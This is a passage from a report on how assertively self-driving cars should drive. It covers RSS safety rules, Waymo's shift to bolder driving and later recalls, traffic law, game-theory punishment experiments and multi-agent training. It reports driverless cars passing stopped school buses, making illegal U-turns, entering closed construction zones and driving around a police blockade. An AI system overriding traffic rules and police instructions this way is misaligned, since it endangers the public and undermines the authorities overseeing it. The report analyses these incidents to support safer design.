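| The leader brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 32.0 m |
| The leader can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

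A car that commits to braking harder can follow much more closely, but its passengers have a rougher ride and the driver behind has less time to react. A car can also follow more closely if it assumes the car ahead will brake more gently, but it may not stop in time if that car brakes harder than assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these braking rates, because they determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

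*SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting traffic, instead estimates the limits from recorded driving, partly to avoid excessive caution. However, recordings contain few emergency stops, so the hardest braking in the data may be well below what a frightened driver can manage. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the car. Any delay in the connection would add to the reaction time, and in the example each extra tenth of a second adds about three metres to the gap.

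### When someone takes the gap

A 40-metre gap is easy to cut into, because a five-metre car that moves into the middle of it has 17.5 metres in front of it and behind it.

Suppose a driver travelling at the same 20 m/s pulls in 7.58 metres ahead, the median gap in the Waymo recordings. To restore its margin, the self-driving car has to fall back about 33 metres, which delays its passengers by 1.6 seconds. If it slows by 2 m/s, this takes about 16 seconds. If another driver fills the gap each time it reopens, the car travels at 18 m/s instead of 20, and a half-hour journey takes 33 minutes. This is annoying for the passengers and everyone stuck behind them, but the car keeps moving. In slow traffic the problem nearly disappears, because at 5 m/s the safe gap is less than six metres, barely enough for another car to enter.

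RSS holds the driver who cuts in too closely responsible for any crash that follows. The two cars were already too close lengthwise, so the danger begins when one of them moves sideways, and that driver has the duty to stop moving over. If that driver carries on, another rule requires any car that can avoid a crash without causing a different one to do so, and its manoeuvre must also end the dangerous situation. The self-driving car therefore has to give the reckless driver room, which is right for safety but also means that drivers can get the space they want by cutting in.

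The designer still chooses how the car makes room. If it brakes at 4 m/s² straight away, it reaches a safe combination of speed and distance in about a second and a half, but by then it has slowed from 72 to 51 km/h, which may surprise the driver behind. If it brakes gently, it stays too close for longer. The right choice depends on the speed of the car in front, and hard braking usually makes sense only when the gap is shrinking. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) explains that a slower car cutting in requires a quick reaction. If the driver in the example were going 2 m/s faster, however, a safe gap would open in about 14 seconds without any braking.

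### Right of way is given, not taken

RSS also limits what the car may do when it has priority. When the car has a green light but another vehicle is stuck across the junction, the car must brake if it has room to. It must also let a pedestrian cross against a red light if it can stop in time, but RSS does not hold the car responsible for hitting someone who steps out too late for it to stop.

With the settings above, the car needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 15 metres from 30 km/h. Anyone who steps out further away than that can count on it stopping, so RSS rules out the car that deters pedestrians by refusing to yield one time in 35. The only remaining deterrent is that the car may be unable to stop in time for someone who steps out closer. Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance, which makes the car safer for pedestrians but also easier to exploit.

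The car still does not have to wait until nobody is near. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car that never made anyone else adjust would block traffic, so RSS lets a car without priority enter a junction as long as the driver with priority can stop in time. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving.

A car could stay within RSS and still make other drivers brake sharply several times a day. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian standing in a residential street needs only 50 centimetres of clearance, so a slow car could come within arm's length of someone without breaking the rule. RSS is designed to prevent collisions, so designers need a separate limit to prevent intimidation.

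### Waymo's change of style

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has made its cars drive more assertively. In WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that Waymo cars used to let the other driver go first whenever both reached a four-way stop together.

Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said Waymo needed this to expand its service in San Francisco because the city is so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One regular passenger had avoided taking Waymo downtown after once waiting several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. By late 2025 she was happy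 to use it there, though her car sometimes passed others closely enough to alarm her.

Other people told Bindley about less welcome behaviour. A driver saw two Waymo cars change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do that. A man on a crosswalk said that a Waymo car started accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. Another Waymo car reportedly set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped another after watching it make an illegal U-turn.

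Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents. He said Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but the rules can conflict. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so Waymo's cars now go around a delivery truck that blocks the lane, as a person would. Bindley told WRVO that the company had denied intending to make the cars bend rules.

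Ludwick's statement is good evidence that the driving style changed, but the sightings are anecdotes and don't show how often the cars break rules. The U-turn is the best attested, because two police officers saw it, but missing a sign is a mistake that may have nothing to do with assertiveness. The report of a car rolling through a stop is the weakest, because a resident heard it from a friend. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Its fleet was also growing, so people would have seen more odd manoeuvres even if each car had driven as before.

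### What the crash record can and can't show

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of streets in the same cities. In 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Independent researchers have found a similar advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The second figure was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate of such crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small. The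 data end in 2024, so they offer little evidence about the driving style that Ludwick described a year later.

None of this shows whether assertiveness made the cars safer or more dangerous, because the comparison is with human drivers and not with an earlier version of the software. A change that made the cars somewhat more dangerous could still leave them far safer than human drivers.

Comparing dates seems more promising. Waymo published the same 82% reduction in December 2025, over about 171 million miles. The total was unchanged six months later, so the 100 million miles in between must have had roughly the same reduction. But some of the earlier miles already included the bolder driving, and the service had changed in other ways. With one of its 2026 updates, Waymo wrote that its operating environment had "changed substantially", with airport trips and a larger service area around San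 Francisco. A harder or easier mix of roads could hide an improvement or a decline in the driving.

An average can also stay the same when one type of crash becomes less common and another more common. Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half their total and 48% fewer than the human benchmark. They had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the benchmark. If hesitating less prevented seven front-to-rear crashes but caused seven more pedestrian crashes, the average would not change, even though pedestrian crashes would double.

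Even a clean comparison would take a long time. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each version of the software would have to drive about 650 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to using mileage as proof of safety for a similar reason. They argue that demonstrating a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers would take about 30 billion miles, and that the count would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

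### School buses, roadworks and police

Regulators have acted on particular failures even while average performance looked good. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after one of its cars in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with flashing red lights. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. The company updated the software in November and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

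The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, records a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles that December. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports further violations after the recall, including one in March 2026 while children were boarding.

At least one case resulted from a remote worker's mistake rather than from assertiveness. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports that in Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car then sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus had active signals, and the worker wrongly answered no. Six vehicles passed the bus, one of them Waymo's, and there was no crash.

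The freeway cases are harder to excuse. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway trips in several cities to improve how its cars handled roadworks. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reports that in June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars that might enter closed construction zones at speed. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The incidents behind the order included three cars driving into an active construction zone near Burlingame and another trying to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions,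 and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. To return to California's freeways, it must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles.

Later that month the company issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police used hand signals.

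The car may have driven around the police blockade by following logic similar to what usefully takes it around a delivery truck. No published evidence establishes that link, and the car may instead have failed to recognise what the patrol vehicles were doing. With both the school buses and the hand signals, the car could stop correctly and then set off too soon. A designer might therefore require stronger evidence for starting again than for stopping.

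Waymo's 82% leaves these freeway incidents out twice over, because it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes that injured someone.

### What the law requires

California applies its ordinary traffic code to driverless cars. The code bans following another vehicle more closely than is reasonable and prudent, but sets no minimum distance. A pedestrian may not step suddenly into the path of a car that is dangerously close, but if one does, the driver must still take due care. This is similar to the RSS rule that right of way is given, not taken. When Bindley wrote in December 2025, police could not cite a car that had no driver. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has let them issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The DMV's stronger power is its control over the company's permission to operate, as the freeway order showed.

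The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader standard, that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Under the Act, a car travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, which leaves some room for cases like the double yellow line. Under the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, a driver should drop back to restore a two-second gap when someone overtakes and pulls into the space ahead. At 20 m/s, that gap is 40 metres, the same as in the RSS example.

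UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person stays ready to take over, so it stops short of full self-driving, but it contains the most precise numbers. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, or about 27 metres. The RSS formula gives 30 metres with the settings used above. After a cut-in, the car must restore its distance at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. If a slower car cuts in after visibly moving over, the automated car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

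closing speed / 12 + 0.35,

with the speed in metres per second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres.

A policy that breaks minor rules when it is safe would probably have more trouble in California, where police can report each violation, than under the British standard. California's rules, the British standard and the UN regulation would not let a car hold its speed to punish someone who had already taken the gap.

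### Choosing how assertive to be

A single setting for the whole city would make the car too timid at a busy four-way stop or too bold beside a school. A designer could instead choose the setting for each kind of situation, in this order:

1. **Exclude the situations in which the car should never press ahead.** These include a stopped school bus, a police officer directing traffic, roadworks, a child near the kerb and a pedestrian who hasn't looked up. Here the car waits until it has good evidence that it may go. Where a mistake could kill someone, one remote worker's answer is not enough.
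2. **Check that the car can still avoid a crash if the other person doesn't give way.** If it can't, it should not begin the manoeuvre, however likely the other person is to yield.
3. **Limit what the car imposes on others.** For example, the designer might let it merge only if the driver behind can adjust by braking at 1.5 m/s² or less. If that driver is 20 metres back and closing at 5 m/s, takes a second to react and wants to keep five metres clear, they need to brake at 1.25 m/s², so the merge is acceptable. At 15 metres they would need 2.5 m/s², and the car should wait.
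4. **Show the intention early and leave time for an answer.** At a four-way stop, the car can roll forward slightly when its turn comes, continue if the other driver holds back, and stop if they don't. Near pedestrians it should keep a wider distance than the collision limit requires.
5. **Change one situation at a time and compare.** Cars chosen at random can run the new setting on the same streets and at the same hours as cars with the old one. Hard braking by other drivers is common enough to measure within weeks, while injury crashes are not. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn, though, that near misses may not predict the rarest and most difficult crashes, so a good result here does not prove that the new setting is safe.

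A car is probably too timid if it regularly lets its turn pass at junctions, waits much longer than human drivers do for the same gap, or brakes for people who had no intention of crossing. Another sign is that passengers avoid districts where the car gets stuck. It is too bold if other drivers often have to brake sharply for it, if pedestrians jump back or stop halfway across, or if it starts manoeuvres and has to abandon them. Repeated police notices for the same offence also suggest that it is too bold, even when nobody has been hurt.

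Horn-sounding and rear-end crashes can each be a sign that a self-driving car is either too cautious or too assertive. Drivers sound their horns at a car that won't go and at one that has just pushed in. A car can be hit from behind because it braked unnecessarily or because it pulled into a gap that was too short. The designer needs the recording of the seconds before the crash to tell which setting to change.

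## Keeping give-and-take alive over repeated encounters

In a single encounter, a self-driving car can do little to discourage someone who pushes in, because it has to brake for them. If the two meet again, the car can treat that person according to what they did last time. This allows reciprocity, which means giving way now because the other side did so before or will probably do so later. Neighbours on a narrow street share the road in this way without signs or signals.

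### What repetition changes

In the game of chicken used earlier, each side gets 70 points when both yield. A person who goes while the car yields gets 100, and one who yields while the car goes gets 20. Suppose that after every encounter there is a probability δ that the same two will meet again. Someone who yields every time to a car that also yields can expect

70 + 70δ + 70δ² + … = 70 / (1 − δ).

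If this person pushes ahead once and the car then goes first at every later meeting, they get 100 now and 20 each time after that, or 100 + 20δ / (1 − δ) in total. Yielding gives them more if δ is above 0.375. A more forgiving car goes first only at the next meeting and then returns to yielding. The person then compares 100 + 20δ with 70 + 70δ, and yielding gives them more if δ is above 0.6. A δ of 0.375 means 0.6 further meetings on average and a δ of 0.6 means 1.5, so the milder punishment works only on people who meet the car more often.

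These calculations are instances of the folk theorem in game theory. If players are likely enough to meet again, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than the minimum the other could hold them to. Here a car that always goes can hold the other road user to 20 points, which they get by yielding. Mutual yielding gives them well over that minimum, as does taking turns, which gives each side an average of 60. An arrangement in which the car gives way two times out of three also meets the condition, though it gives the other road user an average of 73 points and the car only 47. The theorem therefore shows that repetition can support cooperation, but not that the cooperation will be fair or that it will happen at all.

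Tit-for-tat is the simplest strategy that uses repetition. The player cooperates at the first meeting and afterwards copies what the other player did last time. A car that follows it needs to remember only its last encounter with each person, and people can work out what it is doing.

The threat can fail on a real road because a person who is due to be punished can push ahead again. In the table, both sides would then get nothing, but a real car has to brake to avoid a crash, so the person gets away with it a second time. The car needs a punishment it can carry out without risking a collision.

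### Stackelberg punishment on a one-lane bridge

Cooper and colleagues looked for a punishment that also costs the car as little as possible. In what they call a Stackelberg punishment, the car commits to the policy that gives it the highest payoff while keeping the other driver's payoff at or below a cap, θ. In the notation used earlier for Stackelberg games, with V_B for the other driver's payoff, the car chooses the π_A that

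maximises V_A(π_A, M(π_A)), subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ.

Without a cap, this is an ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium. On the one-lane bridge described earlier, the harshest punishment would be to block the other driver forever, but then the self-driving car would never get across either.

The researchers tested the idea in an online game. A human driver met a virtual self-driving car at the bridge 20 times in a row and had the right of way in half of the rounds. The human earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

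For the 18 people in the control group, the car respected the right of way but backed off the bridge whenever the human drove onto it out of turn. For the other 37, it did the same until the human bullied it, and then punished them in the next round. It drove onto the bridge and crept across, blocking the human for 18 seconds so that they could earn no more than two cents. If the human let the car have its turn, the car cooperated again in the following round. The car also sounded its horn while a human was bullying it and throughout every punishment round.

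The two-cent cap, which may look severe for such a small offence, made the human lose more than they had gained by bullying. In the simplified version of the game that the researchers used to compute the policy, a human earned about 12 cents by crossing first and 10 by crossing second, so bullying gained them about two cents. If the car had merely gone first in the next round, the human would have lost at most those two cents, and nothing if the car had the right of way anyway. When the car crept across instead, the human lost eight to ten cents.

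About 15% of each group never bullied the car. In the control group, all 16 people who bullied it once did so again, compared with 17 of the 31 in the treated group. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016). Most people in the control group knew they were taking advantage of the car, since only 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the treated group. The punished drivers didn't seem to resent the car much, as 85% of the treated group called its driving fair, close to the 91% in the control group.

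The result is harder to interpret because Cooper and colleagues did not test the horn and the punishment separately. They found that without the horn, participants did not understand why the car was behaving as it did. Comments in the exit survey suggest that people stopped because of the punishment, but some may have stopped because a car was honking at them. More than half of those who bullied the car did it again, even though the game was designed to make the punishment clear and certain.

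### From the bridge to the street

Each participant met the same car 20 times within minutes. On a city street, a commuter might have one contested encounter every working day with a car from a fleet of a thousand. If each car keeps a record of only its own encounters, the commuter will wait about four years, on average, to meet the one they pushed in front of, so they have little reason to give up a few seconds today to avoid being delayed by it then.

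The company could pool all its cars' records of past encounters, so that the commuter would face the consequences the next morning, but it would have to identify people to do so. A number plate identifies a vehicle but not who was driving, so one member of a household could be punished for what another did. Pedestrians have no plates, and recognising them would take something like face recognition. The resulting database would record where people were and when, even though they never agreed to use the service. A company could limit the harm by storing only number plates and deleting them after a week. That would be long enough to deter a daily commuter, but somebody who meets the fleet twice a year would be hard to deter however long the company kept the data.

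People also have to connect the punishment with the offence. On the bridge, the punishment came seconds later, with a horn blaring. A driver who gets stuck behind a slow self-driving car on Wednesday will probably conclude that self-driving cars are slow, without thinking of what they did on Tuesday.

Mistakes weaken the deterrent as well as being unfair. Suppose the car recognises a real offence with probability h and wrongly sees one in a fair encounter with probability e. With the payoffs above, a single punished round deters people only if the chance of meeting again exceeds

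0.6 / (h − 1.6e).

People gain less from behaving well if the car sometimes punishes them by mistake. If the car catches 90% of offences and wrongly punishes 10% of fair encounters, the threshold probability of meeting again, above which punishment works, rises from 0.6 to 0.81. If it catches 80% and wrongly punishes 15%, the threshold is above 1, so punishment fails to deter even people who are certain to meet the car again. Permanent punishment is even worse in the long run, because with an error rate of only 5%, a car would on average start punishing a perfectly considerate neighbour after 20 meetings.

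The punished party may also retaliate. When two tit-for-tat players meet and one misjudges the other, they punish each other in alternate rounds until another mistake ends the cycle. A car can break the cycle by ignoring some apparent offences, but opportunists also benefit from that leniency.

Blocking a driver as punishment also delays the people behind. A lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour receives one every six seconds, so an 18-second block would hold up three more drivers who had done nothing wrong, along with the passengers in the self-driving car. Longer stoppages are much worse. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a post about six driverless Cruise taxis that stood at a San Francisco intersection for 20 minutes and brought traffic to a standstill. Those cars were not punishing anyone, but a deliberate block of the same length would delay bystanders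 just as much. Many traffic codes also forbid drivers to obstruct others without good cause and reserve the horn for warnings. A company that programmed its cars to block people would have difficulty arguing that the obstruction was accidental.

The remaining option is to withhold favours, for example by refusing to open a gap for a merging driver. This penalty is safe and probably lawful, but weak. In the earlier merging example, the queue-jumper saved 30 seconds, while a gap was worth 10 seconds to an ordinary driver. To cancel out the gain, the fleet would have to recognise the queue-jumper and refuse it a gap three times. Direct punishment is therefore more plausible on a private site, or on a rural road where the same few vehicles meet daily, than in a city.

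### When nobody has to give way

Cooperation can also develop without punishment, if people get into the habit of taking turns. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied how driver assistance affects that habit. They paired 300 people online. Each pair steered two palm-sized robot cars towards each other along a single-lane road ten times, with each player watching through a camera on their own car. The bonus for a round started at $1.50 and shrank steadily to nothing over 30 seconds, and a crash earned nothing. A player could avoid a crash by pulling off the road, where the car moved 75% slower.

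In the main experiment, 120 pairs drove with automatic emergency braking, automatic emergency steering, both or neither. Half of the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table gives the share of rounds in which the players were taking turns giving way.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None (manual driving) | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
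| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Each figure comes from only 15 pairs, so a few pairs who settled into a regular pattern could shift it considerably, but the difference between the rows is large. With automatic steering, players sped up, drove straight at each other and let the cars swerve at the last moment. They also sent fewer messages, and the cars often passed each other before the recipient could read one.

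The payoffs explain much of this. Let b be the reward for driving straight through, c the cost of pulling off the road by hand, and c* the cost when the car swerves automatically. If b is 10, c is 4 and c* is 3, a player earns:

| | Other goes straight | Other pulls off |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual driving | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | 7 | 10 |
| Pull off | 6 | 6 |

In manual driving this is a game of chicken, because when the other driver goes straight, pulling off earns 6 and going straight earns 0. Automatic steering raises that 0 to 7, so going straight is better whatever the other driver does. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both drivers then make the individually best choice and earn 7 each, when they could average 8 by taking turns.

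The game only partly resembles an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which the players would do better if both cooperated in the same round. Here they earn only 6 each if both pull off. Driving straight at each other leaves them worse off only compared with taking turns, and only if c* is more than half of c. If the automatic swerve cost 1 instead of 3, both would earn 9 by driving straight, which is more than they would average by taking turns.

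The players' earnings suggest that the experiment was closer to that second case. With messages available, those with automatic steering earned an average of 65 cents a round, against 56 cents for those driving manually. They also earned more than the players in other groups who had managed to take turns. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference as a surcharge that manual drivers paid for the chance to reciprocate. But the researchers assigned people to the groups, so the figure doesn't show what anyone would willingly pay. The players did value consideration, since they were more satisfied with a partner who gave way to them, whatever they earned.

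Payoffs, too, are only part of the explanation. When braking and steering were combined, the automatic swerve was so slow that players lost less by pulling off by hand, which should have restored the game of chicken. Players gave way again, but they rarely took turns, even when they could send messages.

In a follow-up with 30 more pairs, half gained automatic steering after five rounds and half lost it. Those who gained it stopped giving way almost immediately. Those who lost it did not start giving way significantly more often, although crashing had become possible again. Because this last result comes from 15 pairs playing five more rounds, it is weak evidence that the habit of not giving way persists, and it does not show for how long. Still, if time spent with such a system makes people less considerate in ordinary cars, it would also harm drivers who never use one.

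*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared the robot cars with identical virtual ones, using 120 pairs of players. Without automatic steering, messages raised turn-taking from 4.7% to 24.7% with real cars, but only from 15.3% to 17.3% with virtual ones. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any version. One player reported not being "really concerned about the other driver". The real-car results in manual driving differ from the 2023 results by about one round in 150, so the two papers may share those sessions and should not count as independent confirmation. The virtual sessions add the finding that people respond to messages differently when they know that nothing on the screen is real.

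All of these players were people with driver assistance, and both sides always had the same kind. A self-driving car that swerves or backs off from every conflict would still protect the drivers it meets in a similar way, because they could go straight without danger. More encouragingly, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which just one player gave way from 34.6% to 48.6% when there were no messages, apparently because the slower approach gave people time to see what the other was doing. Players were also more likely to start taking turns when one of them pulled off slowly and at a distance. A self-driving car can copy that by slowing early and leaving the other driver time to choose.

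### Signalling with movement

Slowing early only helps if people can tell why the car is slowing. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars for "The Halting Problem". The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one scene where a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. As the car slows, the two adults wave it on. Instead, it stops beside them for 11 seconds, then starts moving just as they begin to cross, so they have to jump back.

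The car was cautious throughout, but its movements amounted to an offer to wait, which it withdrew once the family accepted. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) describe the same pattern between cars in *Walking with Robots*. A self-driving car seems to wait for another driver and then moves off at the same moment as the driver, so both stop again and it is unclear who will go. They also filmed cleaning robots in an airport, where a robot's sudden stop could make the people around it stop too.

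Enthusiasts' online footage can't show how common such stand-offs are, and the software has changed a good deal since 2023. But in February 2026, Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) reported that Brown was still seeing the problem at American four-way stops, where the cars drive up, stop and take a long time to decide. Hannah Pelikan, who films self-driving shuttle buses, says there that human interaction has no "time-out mode". If people make room for the car, it should take the opportunity quickly. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), which examines stopping as a fallback, similarly argues that cars in cities need to interact with people instead of waiting passively.

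Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, writes that human drivers combine small movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. The review *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* cites a study in which drivers edged forward to signal to oncoming cars that they wanted to enter a two-way street.

Such signals are credible because they commit the driver. A car that has edged into a junction has taken up some of the space, and one that has braked early has lost time. This suggests that once a self-driving car has slowed enough for people at the kerb to think it is waiting for them, it should keep waiting until they have crossed or clearly declined. If they wave it on and the way is clear, it should go promptly, but slowly enough to stop if they change their minds.

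### Lights, displays and the horn

Designers have also proposed lights and screens on the outside of the car, which researchers call external human–machine interfaces. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested a cyan light band that pulsed when the car intended to yield. In virtual reality, 40 people who had not been told what the light meant each met the car as a pedestrian, a driver and a cyclist, with and without the light.

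In the drivers' scenario, three cars arrived at a junction where German priority rules required each of them to wait for another. The light helped break this deadlock, and drivers entered the junction after 13.8 seconds on average, compared with 15.1 without it. Cyclists, who had the right of way over a turning car, took longer with the light (20.2 seconds compared with 18.8), and it made no significant difference to when pedestrians stepped out. Yet people in all three roles felt safer with the light, with an average rating of 1.6 compared with 0.6 without it, on a scale from −3 to 3.

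Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. This fits how people felt, but the light sped up only the drivers. The cyclists may have spent the extra time working out what the light meant. The participants were also all between 21 and 30, and the messages in the 2025 robot-car study had much less effect on people who knew the cars were virtual.

Words may be clearer than a pulsing light. In Saeki and Shidoji's (2025) driving simulator study, *Comparison of External Human–Machine Interfaces for Presenting the Intention to Yield*, drivers waiting to join a main road decided earlier when the approaching car displayed specific information as text. How well they understood the displays was related to how often they had seen them. But reading text takes longer than noticing a light, and not everyone on a street reads the same language.

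Displays may also interfere with one another. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), pedestrians in virtual reality crossed a street with several lanes. A display on one of two self-driving cars lowered their mental workload, but the benefit disappeared when both cars had one. If that holds on real streets, a display that works well on the first few cars in a city could stop helping once every car has one.

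Some pedestrians hold back because they aren't sure the car has seen them. A light that confirms it is stopping removes that doubt for everyone, including people who would exploit the car. The car always yielded in Colley and colleagues' trial, so the experiment could not show whether people began to push in front of it. A designer can limit the risk by lighting the band only when the car would yield anyway, because the other side has priority or because everyone is waiting for everyone else. The light should also come on only once the car has begun to brake, since a person who trusts it might otherwise step out while the car is still moving fast.

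A display that signals "I am going" is less useful, because people will soon learn to ignore it if the car stops for anyone who does. The horn has the same weakness, and on a busy street several people may each wonder whether it is meant for them, so it is best kept for warnings.

In the robot-car experiment, messages mattered most after one player had given way, when they made the other more likely to return the favour in the next round. A self-driving car could similarly display a thank-you whenever a driver lets it in, without keeping a record of who that driver was. People feel less guilt towards machines than towards each other, so thanks from a machine may have less effect. A trial could test this by comparing how often regular commuters let in cars that thank them and cars that don't.

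## Training a driving policy among many agents

Writing a rule by hand for every merge, crossing and four-way stop is slow, so many engineers train a policy in simulated traffic instead. How the policy drives depends on the rewards they choose and on the other road users it trains with.

### Learning while everyone else learns

Engineers usually describe the simulated traffic as a Markov game. At each moment the road is in a state s, which records where every vehicle and person is and how fast each is moving. Agent i, which may be a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian, receives only part of this information, its observation o_i, and takes an action a_i, such as braking. The current state and everyone's actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward r_i. Its policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. Training adjusts the policy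 to raise the expected total

r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …,

where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

A common training method, proximal policy optimisation, works in rounds. The agents drive with their current policy, and the software records what they observed, what they did and how much reward they received. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each situation. If braking led to more reward than the critic estimated, the software makes braking slightly more likely in similar situations, and if it led to less, slightly less likely. The agents then drive with the adjusted policy in the next round.

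If everyone else on the road follows fixed rules, training a driving policy means searching for the best response to those rules. When the others are learning too, the best response keeps changing. Suppose that every car in a simulation plays the game of chicken from the start of this report and begins by yielding 90% of the time. Going earns 90 points on average and yielding earns 65, so each car learns to go more often. Once they all yield only 20% of the time, going earns 20 and yielding earns 30, so each car has to learn to yield more often.

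In independent learning, each agent treats the others as part of the environment and ignores the fact that they are learning too. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that this needs little computation and matches what a real car can observe, since it can't see other people's intentions. But an agent's experience goes out of date as the others learn, and the policies may keep cycling as each adapts to the others.

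In centralized training with decentralized execution, the critic receives data about the whole road during training. It can then separate the effect of an agent's own braking from the effect of someone else making room. Each policy receives only its own agent's observations, so the cars can drive without the critic after training.

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the agents, and the policy learns from all of their experience. The traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves, so nobody has to design increasingly difficult exercises. Engineers can combine self-play with either of the other methods, because self-play determines which policy drives the other agents, not what the critic can see.

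### Gigaflow

The largest demonstration of self-play for driving is Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). It introduces Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000.

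The policy never trained on human driving. It earned rewards for reaching its destination, making progress and keeping to its lane, and penalties for things like collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The software drew the weights on these terms at random for each agent. An agent with a low weight on red lights was more willing to run them, and a small number of agents drove against the traffic. Each agent received its own weights as input but not those of the others, so it had to cope with agents whose driving style it did not know.

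Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some agents erratic, to train a defensive driver that does not need cooperation from others to stay safe. Up to 5% of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.

The researchers then tested the policy on three benchmarks it had not trained on, and it beat the best specialised policies on all three. On Waymax, which uses the Waymo recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

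These results are weaker evidence about driving among people than they may seem. On Waymax, simple rules control the other cars' speeds and only their routes come from human drivers, although the paper describes the policy as driving "amidst recorded human drivers". None of those cars could learn that the policy gives way. The figure of more than three million kilometres between incidents comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy, all set to put safety first. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and largely left out the cameras and other sensors.

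### Faster simulators and an attempt to repeat the result

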